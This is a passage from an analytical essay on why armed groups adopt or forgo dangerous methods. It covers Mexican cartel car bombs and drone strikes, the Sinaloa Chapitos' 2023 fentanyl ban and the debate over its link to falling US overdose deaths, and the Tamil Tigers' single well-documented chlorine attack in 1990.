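Mexican gangs began using explosives on a new scale around the time Stratfor published its explanation. The army recorded no bombs dropped from drones before 2020, but counted 605 such attacks from then to mid-2023 (CBS News, 2023). Verza (2026) reports in *Why Mexican cartels are increasingly using car bombs and other explosives* that gangs also buried improvised mines to protect territory, and that roadway bombs in Jalisco killed six people and injured 14 in 2023.

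In February 2025 the United States designated six Mexican groups as foreign terrorist organisations, including the Sinaloa Cartel and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Small Wars Journal's *Hybrid Violence in Mexico* (2026) lists attacks that followed. In May a bomb attributed to the Jalisco cartel destroyed an armoured vehicle and killed all eight soldiers inside. In October three drones dropped explosives on an anti-kidnapping unit in Tijuana, close to the American border, but hurt nobody. On 6 December a pickup truck blew up outside a community police station in Coahuayana, Michoacán. Both men in the truck reportedly died, so Small Wars Journal (2025) suggested the bomb might have gone off too early. Verza puts the death toll at five.

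Mexican forces killed the Jalisco cartel's leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as "El Mencho", on 22 February 2026. On 30 August, a vehicle exploded outside the police headquarters in Ojocaliente, a small city in Zacatecas. The state governor said that a gang appeared to be retaliating for the arrest of one of its members the day before (Díaz and Alexander, 2026, *Bomb attacks by Mexican gangs on the rise, officials say*). The bomb contained 200 kilograms of explosives, injured 11 people and damaged more than 60 homes. Nobody died, but the earlier restraint on bomb size no longer held, since this bomb was about twenty times the size of the Juárez bomb of 2010 and twice the weight of the one that killed 21 people at the Bogotá bookshop.

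The available counts come from different bodies that measure different things:

| What was counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Car bombs, national, including failures (Bunker and Sullivan) | July 2010 to July 2012 | about 20 |
| Car bombs, national, army figures (CBS News) | 2022 | 1 |
| Car bombs, national, army figures (CBS News) | part of 2023 | 6 |
| Drone bombings, national, army figures (Small Wars Journal) | 2020 | 5 |
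| Drone bombings, national, army figures (Small Wars Journal) | first half of 2023 | about 260 |
| Drone strikes, national, mainly from news reports (CTC Sentinel (2026)) | 2026, to the end of August | at least 54 |
| Mines and other remote explosives, Michoacán (CTC Sentinel) | 2026, to the end of August | at least 33 |
| Bombings, Zacatecas, state security chief (Díaz and Alexander) | 2024, 2025, 2026 to August | 1, 6, 10 |
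| Attacks with explosives, Zacatecas, state attorney general (Verza) | 2026, to early September | 23, six of them with cars or motorcycles |

The army's drone records cannot be compared with counts drawn from news reports, so the figures do not show a fall since 2023. Journalists in cartel territory often censor themselves, and people in parts of Michoacán told reporters in 2023 that drone bombings happened almost daily. Seizures suggest growth. Mexico News Daily (2026) reports that state forces in Michoacán neutralised 1,645 improvised devices in 2025, 122.5% more than the year before, not counting those found by the army and National Guard. Officials and analysts told The Spokesman-Review that cartels had loaded drones with toxic chemicals as well as bombs.

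### Local support and Escobar's fate

The need for local support seems to influence which groups use bombs, and where. After interviewing people in three Mexican states in late 2021, Felbab-Brown described the Sinaloa Cartel as limiting its violence, keeping extortion predictable and giving money to churches and schools. The Jalisco cartel, by contrast, tried to be more visibly violent than anyone else. Authorities have blamed the Jalisco cartel for both the Coahuayana and Ojocaliente bombs, as the theory would predict.

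But the Sinaloa Cartel's moderation varies by place. Felbab-Brown found it much less generous in Acapulco than in its home state. In 2012 a Mexican official told reporters that the cartel was the main user of car bombs in the contested cities of the north-east. A cartel that needs local support at home can still plant bombs in a rival's city.

Fear of Escobar's fate has become a weaker reason for cartels to hold back. It can restrain a cartel only if avoiding bombs spares cartels that fate. The United States designated both the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels as terrorist organizations, along with groups that had done far less, so a cartel could no longer avoid the label by avoiding bombs. Caution did not protect individual leaders either. Ismael Zambada of the Sinaloa Cartel, whom Felbab-Brown called a "brainy old-timer", was convicted in an American court after decades in the trade. In the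 terms of Lessing's theory, the extra punishment for bombing has shrunk because the ordinary punishment has grown. Some of that extra punishment remains, since President Donald Trump has repeatedly threatened military action, and an attack on the scale of the DAS bombing could well provoke it.

Small Wars Journal argues that the terrorist designations led groups to adapt instead of holding back, as they split, used proxies and copied insurgents. The groups showed no sign of restraint in 2025 and 2026, but this is weak evidence that the designations made matters worse, because drone and mine attacks had already been multiplying for years. Much of that growth came under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who avoided confronting the cartels. Clashes between security forces and armed groups fell by 15% in 2020, yet the gangs kept arming against one another.

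Pressure from the state has since given them another reason. In CTC Sentinel, the conflict analyst Sandra Pellegrini finds that since 2024 cartels have turned increasingly to methods that limit their exposure, such as forced disappearances, drones and mines. She compares trends and does not test for causes, but more soldiers on the ground make a gunfight more dangerous for gunmen, and a drone or a mine lets them attack without being there. A crackdown on violence in general can therefore make some weapons more attractive.

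Mexican cartels have still not copied Escobar's campaign against airliners, ministries and shopping centres. That may reflect restraint, but cartels that are fighting each other seldom manage to use violence to change government policy, and Mexico's cartels have no particular law they want overturned, as Escobar did.

### How long the lesson lasts

None of these groups kept a standing rule against bombs. When they held back, it was mostly because of what a state had done or might do, and how long they did so varied widely. Escobar's pause ended within months after the government withdrew his terms. Mexican gangs returned to car bombs about a decade after the halt of 2012. Cosa Nostra went about twenty years between the Ciaculli bomb and the murder of Chinnici, and has now gone more than thirty since its last attempted bombing.

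Car bombings probably stopped for longer in Sicily than in Mexico because a single organisation survived there, with members who remembered how the bombs had hurt it and leaders who could make members stop. Mexican groups split, and their successors are often at war with the people who learned from the earlier bombings. The Sinaloa Cartel's factions have been fighting each other since 2024, which has drawn rivals into its territory.

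The Jalisco cartel is now the closest Mexican equivalent to Provenzano's Cosa Nostra. It did not break up when its leader died, and it faces little competition in its home state, where violence fell by 41% in the first eight months of 2026. Pellegrini thinks the cartel is deliberately lying low there. But it is still fighting rivals elsewhere, in Michoacán and Baja California, and authorities blame it for the bomb in Ojocaliente.

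## The Sinaloa Cartel's ban on fentanyl

Crime groups that gave up car bombs rarely announced it, but in 2023 a faction of the Sinaloa Cartel announced a ban on fentanyl. It applied the ban to producers outside the faction and reportedly killed some who disobeyed. Fentanyl is a product rather than a weapon, but this is a rare documented case of a crime group trying to police a dangerous innovation. American agencies count overdose deaths and test seized drugs, so a ban that worked on a large scale should have shown up in their data.

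The faction is called the Chapitos after its leaders, the sons of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. He once led the cartel and is now serving a life sentence in the United States.

### From a private order to public banners

Mexican forces captured one of the sons, Ovidio Guzmán López, in January 2023. On 14 April, American officials announced charges against the Chapitos (DEA, 2023). Prosecutors alleged that the brothers meant to make huge quantities of fentanyl and sell it as cheaply as possible. The drug costs so little to make that the cartel profited immensely even at a wholesale price of 50 cents a pill, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. In May the brothers sent a Mexican news programme a letter denying any part in the trade and blaming independent traffickers in Sinaloa, whom they said they did not control.

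At about the same time, they were ordering those independents to stop. A producer whom InSight Crime's *Weekly InSight* calls Mario heard in mid-May and stopped work immediately. Ríodoce, a weekly newspaper in the state capital, Culiacán, reported the ban on 11 June and dated it to five weeks after the American charges, which fits Mario's account. A freelance cook told the paper that everything had stopped. Someone who arranged chemical shipments from China said the order also covered methamphetamine and gun-running, and that everyone was to wait while the leaders worked out how to avoid arrest. According to the translation by Ivan (2023), *Fentanyl Production Prohibited In Sinaloa*, the cartel had previously banned car theft in 2006 and fuel theft around Culiacán in 2019, and people obeyed the fuel ban.

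On 26 June two men were found dead south of Culiacán on top of more than 20 kilos of fentanyl pills, and two days later a third was found with pills covering his back. All three bodies showed signs of torture. Fentanyl cooks told Ríodoce that gunmen gave first offenders 20 or 30 blows with a wooden paddle and might kill anyone who started cooking it again. Some cooks were thinking of moving their laboratories to other states (Char 2023, *The Costly Price Of Making Fentanyl In Culiacan*, translating Ríodoce's report). In September suppliers sent dealers in Culiacán and Mazatlán phone messages forbidding them to mix fentanyl into other drugs. Witnesses said that killers had left at least a dozen dealers dead with pills strewn around them (Sol Prendido 2023, *'Chapitos' Silence Dealers Still Selling Fentanyl In Sinaloa*).

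The public announcement came only on 2 October, when printed banners appeared on bridges in four municipalities of Sinaloa. They carried the Chapitos' name and forbade anyone in the state to make, sell or move fentanyl, or to sell the chemicals used to make it. State prosecutors could not say who had hung them. Over the next two weeks similar banners went up in Sonora, Tijuana and Baja California Sur. Allies of the Chapitos signed the ones in Sonora and Baja California Sur, but the Tijuana Cartel signed those in Tijuana, according to Mexico News Daily's *Cartels scale up anti-fentanyl campaign*.

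Cartel members then described the ban to The Wall Street Journal. One mid-level operative said he was destroying the 25 laboratories he oversaw. He said others had kept producing fentanyl, "and we are killing them." A local human rights advocate counted about a dozen people from the fentanyl trade who had disappeared in ten days, according to The Week's summary, *Mexico's Sinaloa cartel bans fentanyl, reportedly under pain of death*.

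Most of this testimony comes from anonymous people in the drug trade, some of whom had an interest in making the ban look real. The bodies are better evidence, but they show only that somebody was killing fentanyl producers, which a gang might do for reasons other than enforcing a ban.

### Why forbid other people's fentanyl?

Cartel members told the Journal that the order was meant to relieve pressure from American law enforcement, according to AllSides' *Mexican Sinaloa Cartel's Message to Members* (2023). The Mexican security consultant Eduardo Guerrero thought the brothers feared being arrested and extradited, as their father had been and Ovidio soon would be.

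Fear of arrest explains why the brothers might close their own laboratories. They had reason to close everyone else's because an independent cook in Sinaloa kept his own profits, while the brothers took much of the blame. Of the drug laboratories that the Mexican military had seized under President López Obrador, 89% were in Sinaloa. Schelling made a similar argument about hijackers, whose killings bring extra policing on criminals who gained nothing from them. A cook working near the border between Michoacán and Jalisco told Ríodoce that his group made fentanyl too, but did not want its territory to "heat up like in Sinaloa" (translated in *The DECREE Of The 'Los Chapitos'*, Char 2023). The operative with the 25 laboratories said the leaders hoped the Americans would turn their attention to the rival Jalisco cartel.

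The plan required the United States to ease off, but it did not. On 12 July, about two months after the order, the Treasury sanctioned ten people in a fentanyl network that it said operated under the Chapitos (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Illicit Fentanyl Network Run by Key Sinaloa Cartel Family Members*, 2023). Mexico extradited Ovidio in September. The following month the US attorney general, Merrick Garland, said Ovidio would certainly not be the last of the brothers to face American justice. In Lessing's terms, enforcement was not conditional, because the faction faced the same pursuit whether or not it stopped making fentanyl. American officials had a reasonable excuse, since they could not easily check whether it had stopped.

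A writer in Small Wars Journal cites the ban while suggesting that authorities might offer cartels concessions for trafficking less harmful drugs. The events of 2023 show how hard such a bargain would be. Washington had no way to verify the ban and so had little reason to reward it, which left the brothers little reason to keep it.

### Doubts about the ban

In June, Mike Vigil, a former head of international operations at the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), told Ríodoce he was aware of reports that production had stopped, but he was not convinced and expected any halt to be temporary. After the banners appeared, he called them "pure propaganda" and said the rest of the cartel would never give up its biggest source of money. Leo Silva, another former DEA agent, called the banners a ploy. It was unclear whether the brothers could enforce a ban across Sinaloa, because Ismael Zambada's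 faction controlled much of the state, according to Mexico News Daily's *Banners appear in Sinaloa signed by 'Los Chapitos'*. An American law enforcement official quoted by Western Standard expected the ban to mean nothing "in the aggregate", since traffickers would sell more of other drugs.

A cartel source told VICE News that fentanyl production in Sinaloa never stopped, and that the Chapitos used the ban to take over the trade by killing independent producers. The killings fit this explanation as well as they fit a real ban. The two explanations differ on whether the Chapitos closed their own laboratories, and witnesses contradict one another about that. The Journal's operative said he was destroying laboratories he had run for the cartel. InSight Crime, as summarised by Latin Times, also reported that the cartel stopped its own production in mid-2023 and hired gunmen to kill anyone still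 producing in Sinaloa.

InSight Crime found that much of the production had moved rather than stopped. Seizures suggested that producers had gone north to Baja California and Sonora, although the ban supposedly covered both states. One cook said buyers were paying far less per kilo because parts of the United States had too much fentanyl. If so, a pause would have cost the brothers less than their critics assumed, and the ban had not caused a shortage in those areas.

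### The sudden fall in American deaths

American overdose deaths began to fall in the middle of 2023, within weeks of the order. Final figures show that deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly fentanyl, fell by just over a third, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026) gives a provisional count of about 37,400 for 2025. By February 2026 the death rate for all drugs had fallen for 33 months in a row, from 33.7 per 100,000 people to 20.1, according to *The Deceleration That Refused to Die* (Post, 2026).

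In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov of the University of Maryland, with Reuter, Humphreys and three other colleagues, argued in the journal *Science* that a supply shock, a sudden event that makes a product much scarcer, explained much of the fall in fentanyl overdose deaths. Petrova (2026) gives the fullest public account of their evidence in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*.

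Dealers who run short often dilute a drug instead of raising its price, so falling purity can be a sign of shortage. The average purity of seized fentanyl powder peaked at about 25% in early 2023 and fell to about 11% by the end of 2024. Fentanyl pills also became weaker, and their strength closely tracked the rate of fatal overdoses. However, the samples mix wholesale and street seizures, and wholesale drugs are purer, so a change in the mix could also move the average.

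Forensic laboratories reported 37% fewer fentanyl seizures in the second half of 2024 than at the peak in the first half of 2023. Seizures also fall when the police stop looking. In Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic*, a senior American drug official says this happened after the Trump administration moved thousands of agents to immigration work. But President Trump took office in January 2025, so those transfers cannot explain the earlier fall.

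The third kind of evidence came from drug users on Reddit. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, an earlier analysis by Vangelov and Reuter, found the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 discussions on the main fentanyl forum between January 2020 and June 2023, or about one in 760. From July 2023 to October 2024 it appeared in 143 of 3,993, or one in 28. For a while the moderators banned posts about shortages, and complaints surged again when they lifted the ban. *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, in Filter, a magazine on drug use and drug policy, points out that Reddit users are not typical fentanyl users and objects that weaker powder does not prove that dealers sold fewer bags. That objection to the word "supply" is fair, but less fentanyl per bag would still mean fewer deaths.

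### What Canada implies

None of this shows where the shortage began. To find out, Vangelov and colleagues looked at Canada, where opioid deaths began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Ambulance calls for suspected opioid poisoning and hospital admissions fell too, and Canadian dealers began replacing fentanyl with related compounds, as they tend to do when it is scarce.

Most American fentanyl comes from Mexico, but Canadian traffickers largely make their own. If the Chapitos' order had caused the American shortage, supply in Canada should have changed little. Producers in both countries, however, buy fentanyl's chemical precursors, which originate in China. Vangelov and colleagues therefore suggested a disruption "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", as quoted in Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026).

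The fall in Canadian deaths rules out the ban as the main cause of the shared decline, unless something unrelated cut Canadian deaths in the same months. The ban could still have made a smaller contribution if a chemical shortage reduced deaths in both countries and the ban reduced American deaths somewhat further. The Canadian evidence also doesn't prove that the cause lay in China, because a change in demand common to both countries would look similar.

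The Chinese explanation also has a timing problem. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate on drugs in November 2023, four months after the Reddit complaints began, and China's formal controls on more precursors took effect in September 2024 and July 2025. These measures may have prolonged the shortage, but they came too late to have started it. The explanation therefore requires an earlier change in China, and the public evidence for one is thin. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Chinese government has shut down some suppliers since 2023, and the DEA found that some sellers had become wary of foreign customers. Reuter admitted that the paper was a bit speculative (Stobbe, 2026, *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years*).

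Jonathan Caulkins, another of the paper's authors, is puzzled that traffickers have not found another source of chemicals. Earlier precursor controls often had only brief effects, and this decline has lasted longer than many experts expected, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*.

### The case for the cartel, and the case against any shock

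*Cartel Decapitation Disrupts Fentanyl Supply Chains* (2026), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, reaches a different conclusion. It compares precursor shipments, border seizures and overdose deaths, and places the turning point in spring 2023. It attributes the change to operations against the Sinaloa Cartel, above all the capture of Ovidio Guzmán, and not to precursor rules. This account is the most favourable to the ban, although the paper's published summary does not mention the ban. If the capture frightened Guzmán's brothers into ordering a halt, the order could be one way in which the capture reduced supply.

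Like the ban, this theory doesn't easily explain what happened in Canada or the length of the decline. The Virginia researchers describe sharp but temporary gains that faded as rival factions rebuilt production, yet American deaths kept falling for nearly three years.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Mexican forces capture Ovidio Guzmán | Mexico News Daily |
| Early 2023 | Purity of American fentanyl powder peaks | Petrova |
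| Mid-May 2023 | The Chapitos' order reaches a producer | InSight Crime |
| June 2023 | American overdose death rate peaks | Post |
| July 2023 | Reddit users begin to complain of a drought | Petrova |
| July to September 2023 | Canadian opioid deaths begin to fall | Petrova |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to cooperate on drugs | Petrova |
| September 2024 | China's new precursor controls take effect | Liu |

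The ban's timing fits the decline better than that of the Chinese measures with known dates, but the decline may have followed too quickly for the ban to have caused it. Fentanyl already in Mexican warehouses or on American streets in mid-May would have taken some time to run out, and any fall in purity that began before May must have had another cause.

Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal of the University of Pittsburgh doubt that a supply shock is the main reason deaths fell. Burke had helped to show that American overdose deaths have followed a steady exponential curve since at least the late 1970s. He and Jalal argue that the pandemic pushed deaths above that curve through lost income, social disruption and changes in access to treatment, so a fall was likely once those pressures eased. The extra deaths may also have left fewer people at high risk. They have also linked some of the rise to the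 government's pandemic stimulus cheques, since overdose deaths surged after each of the three rounds. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Burke and Jalal do not rule out a supply shock. Cato's own commentator thinks the *Science* paper overstates China's role.

*What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (*Foreign Affairs*, April 2026), which shares some authors with that paper, notes against the pandemic argument that the decline began well after lockdowns had ended and continued for two years. A return to the old curve also doesn't easily explain how far deaths fell. *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* (Friedman, Palamar and colleagues, 2026) found that deaths in 2024 were well below the curve for the first time. The idea that many of the most vulnerable users had already died fits this finding better, because it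 could keep deaths below the trend for a while.

The strongest challenge to the supply explanation comes from Nabarun Dasgupta, who studies street drugs at the University of North Carolina. He repeated the comparison of purity and deaths from scratch and found a link on the West Coast but none in the Midwest, the South or the Northeast, as he told Gounder in *A shock to the drug trade*. If he is right, a national shortage, whether it began in Sinaloa or in China, cannot fully explain the national decline in deaths. Better access to treatment, fewer young users and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, probably account for some of the rest.

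### Restraint, publicity or monopoly

No available evidence isolates the ban's effect on American deaths. It may have reduced production in Sinaloa for some months and added to a shortage that had other causes. Anyone who claims that it saved tens of thousands of lives has to explain the evidence from Canada, the move to Sonora and Baja California, and a decline in deaths that continued long after the first killings.

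The order was probably real. It circulated privately for more than four months before the banners went up, which a pure publicity campaign would not have needed. Cooks, a chemical broker and cartel members described it separately, and several said they had lost work because of it. But publicity was clearly part of the purpose, since killers covered bodies with pills to show why the victims had died. If the brothers did close their own laboratories, that was self-restraint from fear of arrest. The beatings and killings of independents were policing, whether the aim was to reduce the pressure, remove competitors, or both.

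The faction could police the ban only where it had power. Reuter and Paoli doubted that modern Mexican syndicates could enforce rules as the old mafias did, and the Chapitos could apparently frighten cooks around Culiacán but not stop them from setting up elsewhere. Local groups can control a drug when they control the corners where dealers sell it. Dudley et al. found in *Local Rules, Global Lessons* that criminal groups restricted fentanyl sales in Ciudad Juárez and the cities of Sonora but promoted them in Baja California, the state where the Tijuana Cartel had hung its own banners against the drug.

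InSight Crime expected production to return to Sinaloa if scarcity pushed prices up again. Any ban of this kind has this weakness, because cutting supply makes breaking the ban more profitable.

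## The Tamil Tigers and chlorine in Sri Lanka

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, attacked an army camp with chlorine gas in June 1990, then seem to have used no gas for most of the next 19 years. Unlike the Chapitos, who announced a ban that they may not have kept, the Tigers announced no ban, and no known order from their leaders explains why they held back.

The Tigers fought the Sri Lankan government for about three decades, hoping to create a separate state for the island's Tamil minority. Velupillai Prabhakaran founded the group in 1976 and led it until the army destroyed it in 2009. Few armed groups have had a wider choice of weapons than the Tigers had at their height. They had artillery, a primitive air force and an income of $200 million to $300 million a year, according to Small Wars Journal's *Chemical Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors in Combat* (2026).

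### The siege of East Kiran

After about a year of talks, war broke out again in the second week of June 1990. The Tigers overran the police stations of Batticaloa district, in the east, and surrounded several army camps, including the one at East Kiran. Südasienbüro's *Kurzinformationen* (1990), a German chronology compiled from press and broadcast reports, describes these camps as completely cut off and short of supplies. But government forces were regaining ground in the towns, and the Tigers withdrew from the town of Batticaloa on 20 June.

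About 60 soldiers held the Kiran camp against some 300 Tigers for ten days. At half past five on the last morning, which Small Wars Journal dates to 19 June, a commander saw vapour drifting towards the camp. The Tigers had released chlorine taken from a nearby paper mill. Some soldiers fainted, and the commander struggled to breathe. The men had no gas masks and used wet shirts instead. Then the wind changed and blew the gas back towards the Tigers. A relief column arrived four hours later, when most of the effects had worn off.

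The attack killed no soldiers and left none too ill to defend the camp, according to the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman (2000) in *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism*. The garrison repelled the assault, and the besiegers fled.

Hoffman did more to check the story than anyone else whose account is public. In December 1997 he visited the ruined camp and saw the chlorine drums still on its outskirts. He also interviewed more than a dozen army commanders, intelligence officials, police officers and captured Tigers, and in January 2000 he spoke to an officer who had been inside the camp during the attack. Most of these witnesses were on the government's side, and the captured Tigers may have said what their captors wanted to hear. But if the army had invented the story, it would probably have claimed that the gas killed some soldiers.

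*Chemical Weapons in Sri Lanka* (Sultana 2011), a profile for an Indian defence institute, is more doubtful. It concluded that nobody had found strong evidence that either side used chemical weapons during the war. But it mentions the Kiran attack only as a media report, puts the camp in the wrong district and does not cite Hoffman's fieldwork, so Hoffman is a much better source on this attack.

Hoffman calls the Tigers the first insurgent, guerrilla or terrorist organisation to stage a chemical attack. Small Wars Journal more cautiously calls their attack the first recorded use of chemical weapons by a non-state group in combat. The caution is sensible because the University of Maryland's database of such events begins in 1990, so it cannot rule out an earlier case.

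### Why the Tigers turned to gas

Hoffman first cites a shortage of imported weapons. In 1990 the Tigers were improvising many kinds of arms, and chlorine was available close to the camp. The shortage was probably only partial, since the government had armed the Tigers the year before, when both wanted Indian peacekeeping troops to leave. Small Wars Journal adds that the Tigers were short of time, making a last, desperate attempt to take the camp as a relief column approached.

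Hoffman thinks the Tigers also wanted to frighten other garrisons. On the night of the attack they reportedly announced the use of gas over their own radio network, which they knew the army was monitoring. A senior police commander told Hoffman that in 1987, as the army advanced on the northern city of Jaffna, the Tigers had spread rumours that they were using chemical and biological weapons. Such rumours make later reports harder to judge, because both the group and its enemy may gain from exaggerating its arsenal.

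### One attack or nine?

The Maryland database records nine attacks or attempted attacks in Sri Lanka, which does not necessarily contradict the claim that the Tigers used chlorine once. Binder gives the nine as a total for the country, without naming the agents or the attackers, so the count may include tear gas as well as chlorine. It also rests on public reports from a war in which both sides spread propaganda. START lets the public search for individual events and provides the full data on request. Anyone citing the nine as a tally of gas attacks by the Tigers should check those records first.

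The main claim of a second gas attack concerns Jaffna in November 1995. *Toxic Warfare* (Karasik, 2002), a study for the American think tank RAND, says that the Tigers used gas on troops besieging the city, and that it was their first such attack since 1990. Heavy fighting followed, with 84 dead on both sides, but the study does not attribute those deaths to gas or say which gas was used. It cites only one Agence France-Presse report for this account.

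There are other reasons to be careful with Karasik's account. Karasik defines toxic warfare so broadly that it includes the smoke from a burning fuel depot and an attack on an oil tanker. The account also describes the Tigers' 2001 raid on Sri Lanka's main airport twice, dating it to September in one place and citing a newspaper report from July in the other. Hoffman interviewed officers in Jaffna two years after the supposed gas attack there, and still concluded that the Tigers had given up gas after Kiran. The 1995 report could still be true, but it remains unconfirmed.

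The report from September 2008 is more specific. The army commander, Sarath Fonseka, said the Tigers had fired two canisters of CS, the tear gas police use against rioters, in the northern Wanni region. Sixteen soldiers needed emergency treatment, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The only named source was a general in the middle of an offensive, but he claimed no deaths and named a fairly mild agent, which makes the story more believable. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, so this would count as chemical use, but it would not show that the Tigers had gone back to chlorine.

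Sultana collects several more alarming claims, which deserve less trust. One describes an underground toxicology laboratory in the jungle. Another says that an unnamed Western European country supplied the Tigers with chemical weapons on condition that they used them only against a breakaway faction, not the Sri Lankan army. Both come from one news site, the Asian Tribune. In 2007 the prime minister said the government had evidence that the Tigers planned to use chemical weapons, but such evidence would not show that they had used them.

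Some accounts of the war confuse chemical weapons with thermobaric ones, which kill by blast and heat instead of poison. Sultana's list of alleged chemical attacks by the Tigers includes one in 2005 that killed 13 sailors, but the weapon was reportedly a thermobaric rocket. The Tigers made the same mistake, or found it useful, in August 2001, when they accused the government of buying rockets with "chemical warheads" that were in fact thermobaric.

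Even captured equipment is ambiguous evidence. In March 2009 the army reported finding gas masks and protective suits in a Tiger camp, which the Tigers could have wanted either because they planned to use gas or because they expected the army to use it. The army later said that it had destroyed most of the chemical weapons it had captured and was keeping the rest under strict control. That is hard to reconcile with the government's official denial that it has any chemical weapons, unless the captured weapons were tear gas or something else that the government did not class as a chemical weapon.

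In May 2009, the month the war ended, the pro-Tiger diaspora website Ilankai Tamil Sangam (2009) published a claim that the army had used mustard gas on civilians in a designated "safe zone". It cited an activist report that victims' wounds contained triethanolamine, but that would not identify a weapon, because the chemical is also a common ingredient in cosmetics. In 2011 a United Nations panel could not determine whether related allegations, including the use of white phosphorus and other chemical substances, were credible. It recommended an investigation, which the government refused to hold.

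This sorting leaves one well-supported chlorine attack, one plausible use of tear gas, and one reported gas attack that could have happened. The Tigers may not have stopped using gas entirely, but they used it far less often than the Islamic State later did in Iraq and Syria, even though the Tigers fought on for nearly two decades after Kiran.

### Poor results and better weapons

Hoffman cites the case as evidence that a group that has begun to kill on a larger scale will not necessarily move on to ever worse weapons. He argues that the Tigers gave up gas for internal, tactical reasons, not because they feared condemnation or harm to fellow Tamils. But he also lists public opinion among the plausible explanations, so it remains partly unclear why they stopped.

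The best-documented reason for the Tigers to stop using chlorine is its failure at Kiran, where the gas did not kill the defenders or open the way for the assault. Dropping the method after one crude attack failed would be sensible, but it would not show that the commanders objected to chemical weapons. A more effective gas might have appealed to them.

The Tigers may also have stopped using chlorine because they soon had less need for it. Hoffman notes that their shortage of imported arms had been dramatically reversed by the late 1990s. In March 1999 they shelled an army headquarters at Mannar from seven and eleven kilometres away with heavy mortars, artillery and multi-barrel rocket launchers, killing seven soldiers and three civilians, according to Sri Lanka's The Sunday Times (1999). The newspaper described the purpose of such weapons as causing the most damage to government forces while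 risking as few Tigers as possible. Artillery could do that far more reliably than a cloud of chlorine. If this is why the Tigers stopped, their non-use of chlorine would last only as long as their supply of better weapons.

The timing of the reported tear gas attack fits this explanation. By September 2008 the army had confined the Tigers to parts of two districts, and a weak weapon may have looked worth trying again. But one incident reported by one side is weak evidence.

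### Danger to their own fighters

There is fairly good evidence that the gas blew back at Kiran. Two army officers, one of whom was in the camp, told Hoffman that it did, and the academic Peter Chalk, quoted by Sultana, also described a gas attack that the wind turned against the Tigers. Nobody has shown that this is why they stopped using gas.

The Tigers' leaders are unlikely to have given up gas to spare their own fighters some coughing, because they were willing to accept heavy losses. In July 1991 the Tigers besieged another army camp, at Elephant Pass in the north, and again a relief force was on its way. According to the Sri Lankan news site Colombo Telegraph, they sent in their reserves, many of them children, to take the camp before help arrived. The assault failed, and the Tigers lost about 1,000 fighters.

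Blowback could still have discouraged the Tigers from using gas for a tactical reason, since gas that disables the attackers during their assault is a bad weapon. Elephant Pass is also a useful test of whether they had learned this at Kiran. The two sieges were alike, yet by Karasik's count the Tigers used no gas between 1990 and 1995. Perhaps they had learned from Kiran, but they may also have had no chlorine available, since the supply at Kiran came from a nearby mill.

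### Tamil supporters and foreign opinion

The Tigers depended on support from Tamils in Sri Lanka and abroad, and Hoffman reports that writers most often explain the group's restraint by its fear of losing that support. The choice of target at Kiran fits this explanation, because the camp was isolated and the gas put few civilians at risk. But the Tigers were generally willing to outrage other Tamils. In the same week as the gas attack, gunmen in India murdered the leader of a rival Tamil party and at least a dozen of his colleagues. Indian and Sri Lankan media blamed the Tigers, and Südasienbüro records severe public condemnation. Two other Tamil groups had already complained that the Tigers' offensive in the east would do Tamils more harm than good.

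Donors abroad might have forgiven the killing of rivals more readily than the use of poison. But nobody has produced a document or witness showing that the leadership worried about donors when it considered using gas, so this explanation is an inference from what the group had to lose.

The case that foreign opinion restrained the Tigers is slightly stronger. When they publicly denounced the army's new rockets in 2001, they asked the United States, Britain, the European Union and India to condemn Sri Lanka. They clearly understood that chemical weapons carried a stigma and that foreign governments might act on it, and using gas themselves would have undermined their complaint. But the statement came 11 years after Kiran and concerned the army's weapons, so it cannot show why the Tigers had put aside their own.

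The attack at Kiran also gave the Tigers no reason to think that using gas would bring foreign punishment. Sultana writes that the government at the time did not take the attack seriously and made no effort to inform the international community. In 1997 the United States designated the Tigers as a terrorist organisation, along with 29 other groups, most of which had never used gas. The groups that had not used gas, like the Mexican cartels that the United States designated in 2025, received the label even though they had avoided an especially shocking weapon.

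### The view from inside

The only direct testimony about Prabhakaran's intentions comes from Karuna Amman, who had commanded the Tigers in the east before breaking away. In 2008 Karuna told Dawn that Prabhakaran had once said to his commanders that the Tigers would use chemical weapons "when cornered". By then Karuna was helping the government, which gave him a reason to make his former leader look dangerous. Hoffman's interviews with captured Tigers helped confirm that the Kiran attack happened, but he does not cite them on why the Tigers did not repeat it.

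If Karuna was telling the truth, Prabhakaran had no principle against gas and was keeping it for an emergency. That emergency came within months, as the army drove the Tigers into a shrinking strip of the north-east coast. The army killed Prabhakaran in May 2009. Small Wars Journal finds no significant chemical attack by the group in that period or at any other time after Kiran.

The threat may have been a bluff, like the rumours of 1987, or the Tigers may have had nothing left that would have slowed a modern army now equipped with gas masks. By then they were also fighting among large numbers of Tamil civilians, so any gas would have drifted over the people they claimed to defend. That could have been a reason to hold back even at the end, though no witness has said so.

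## Rebel groups that renounced landmines

The Tamil Tigers left no order explaining why they stopped using gas. The record on landmines is much fuller, because dozens of rebel armies have signed a document giving them up. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, so it kills farmers and children as readily as soldiers, sometimes years after a war has ended.

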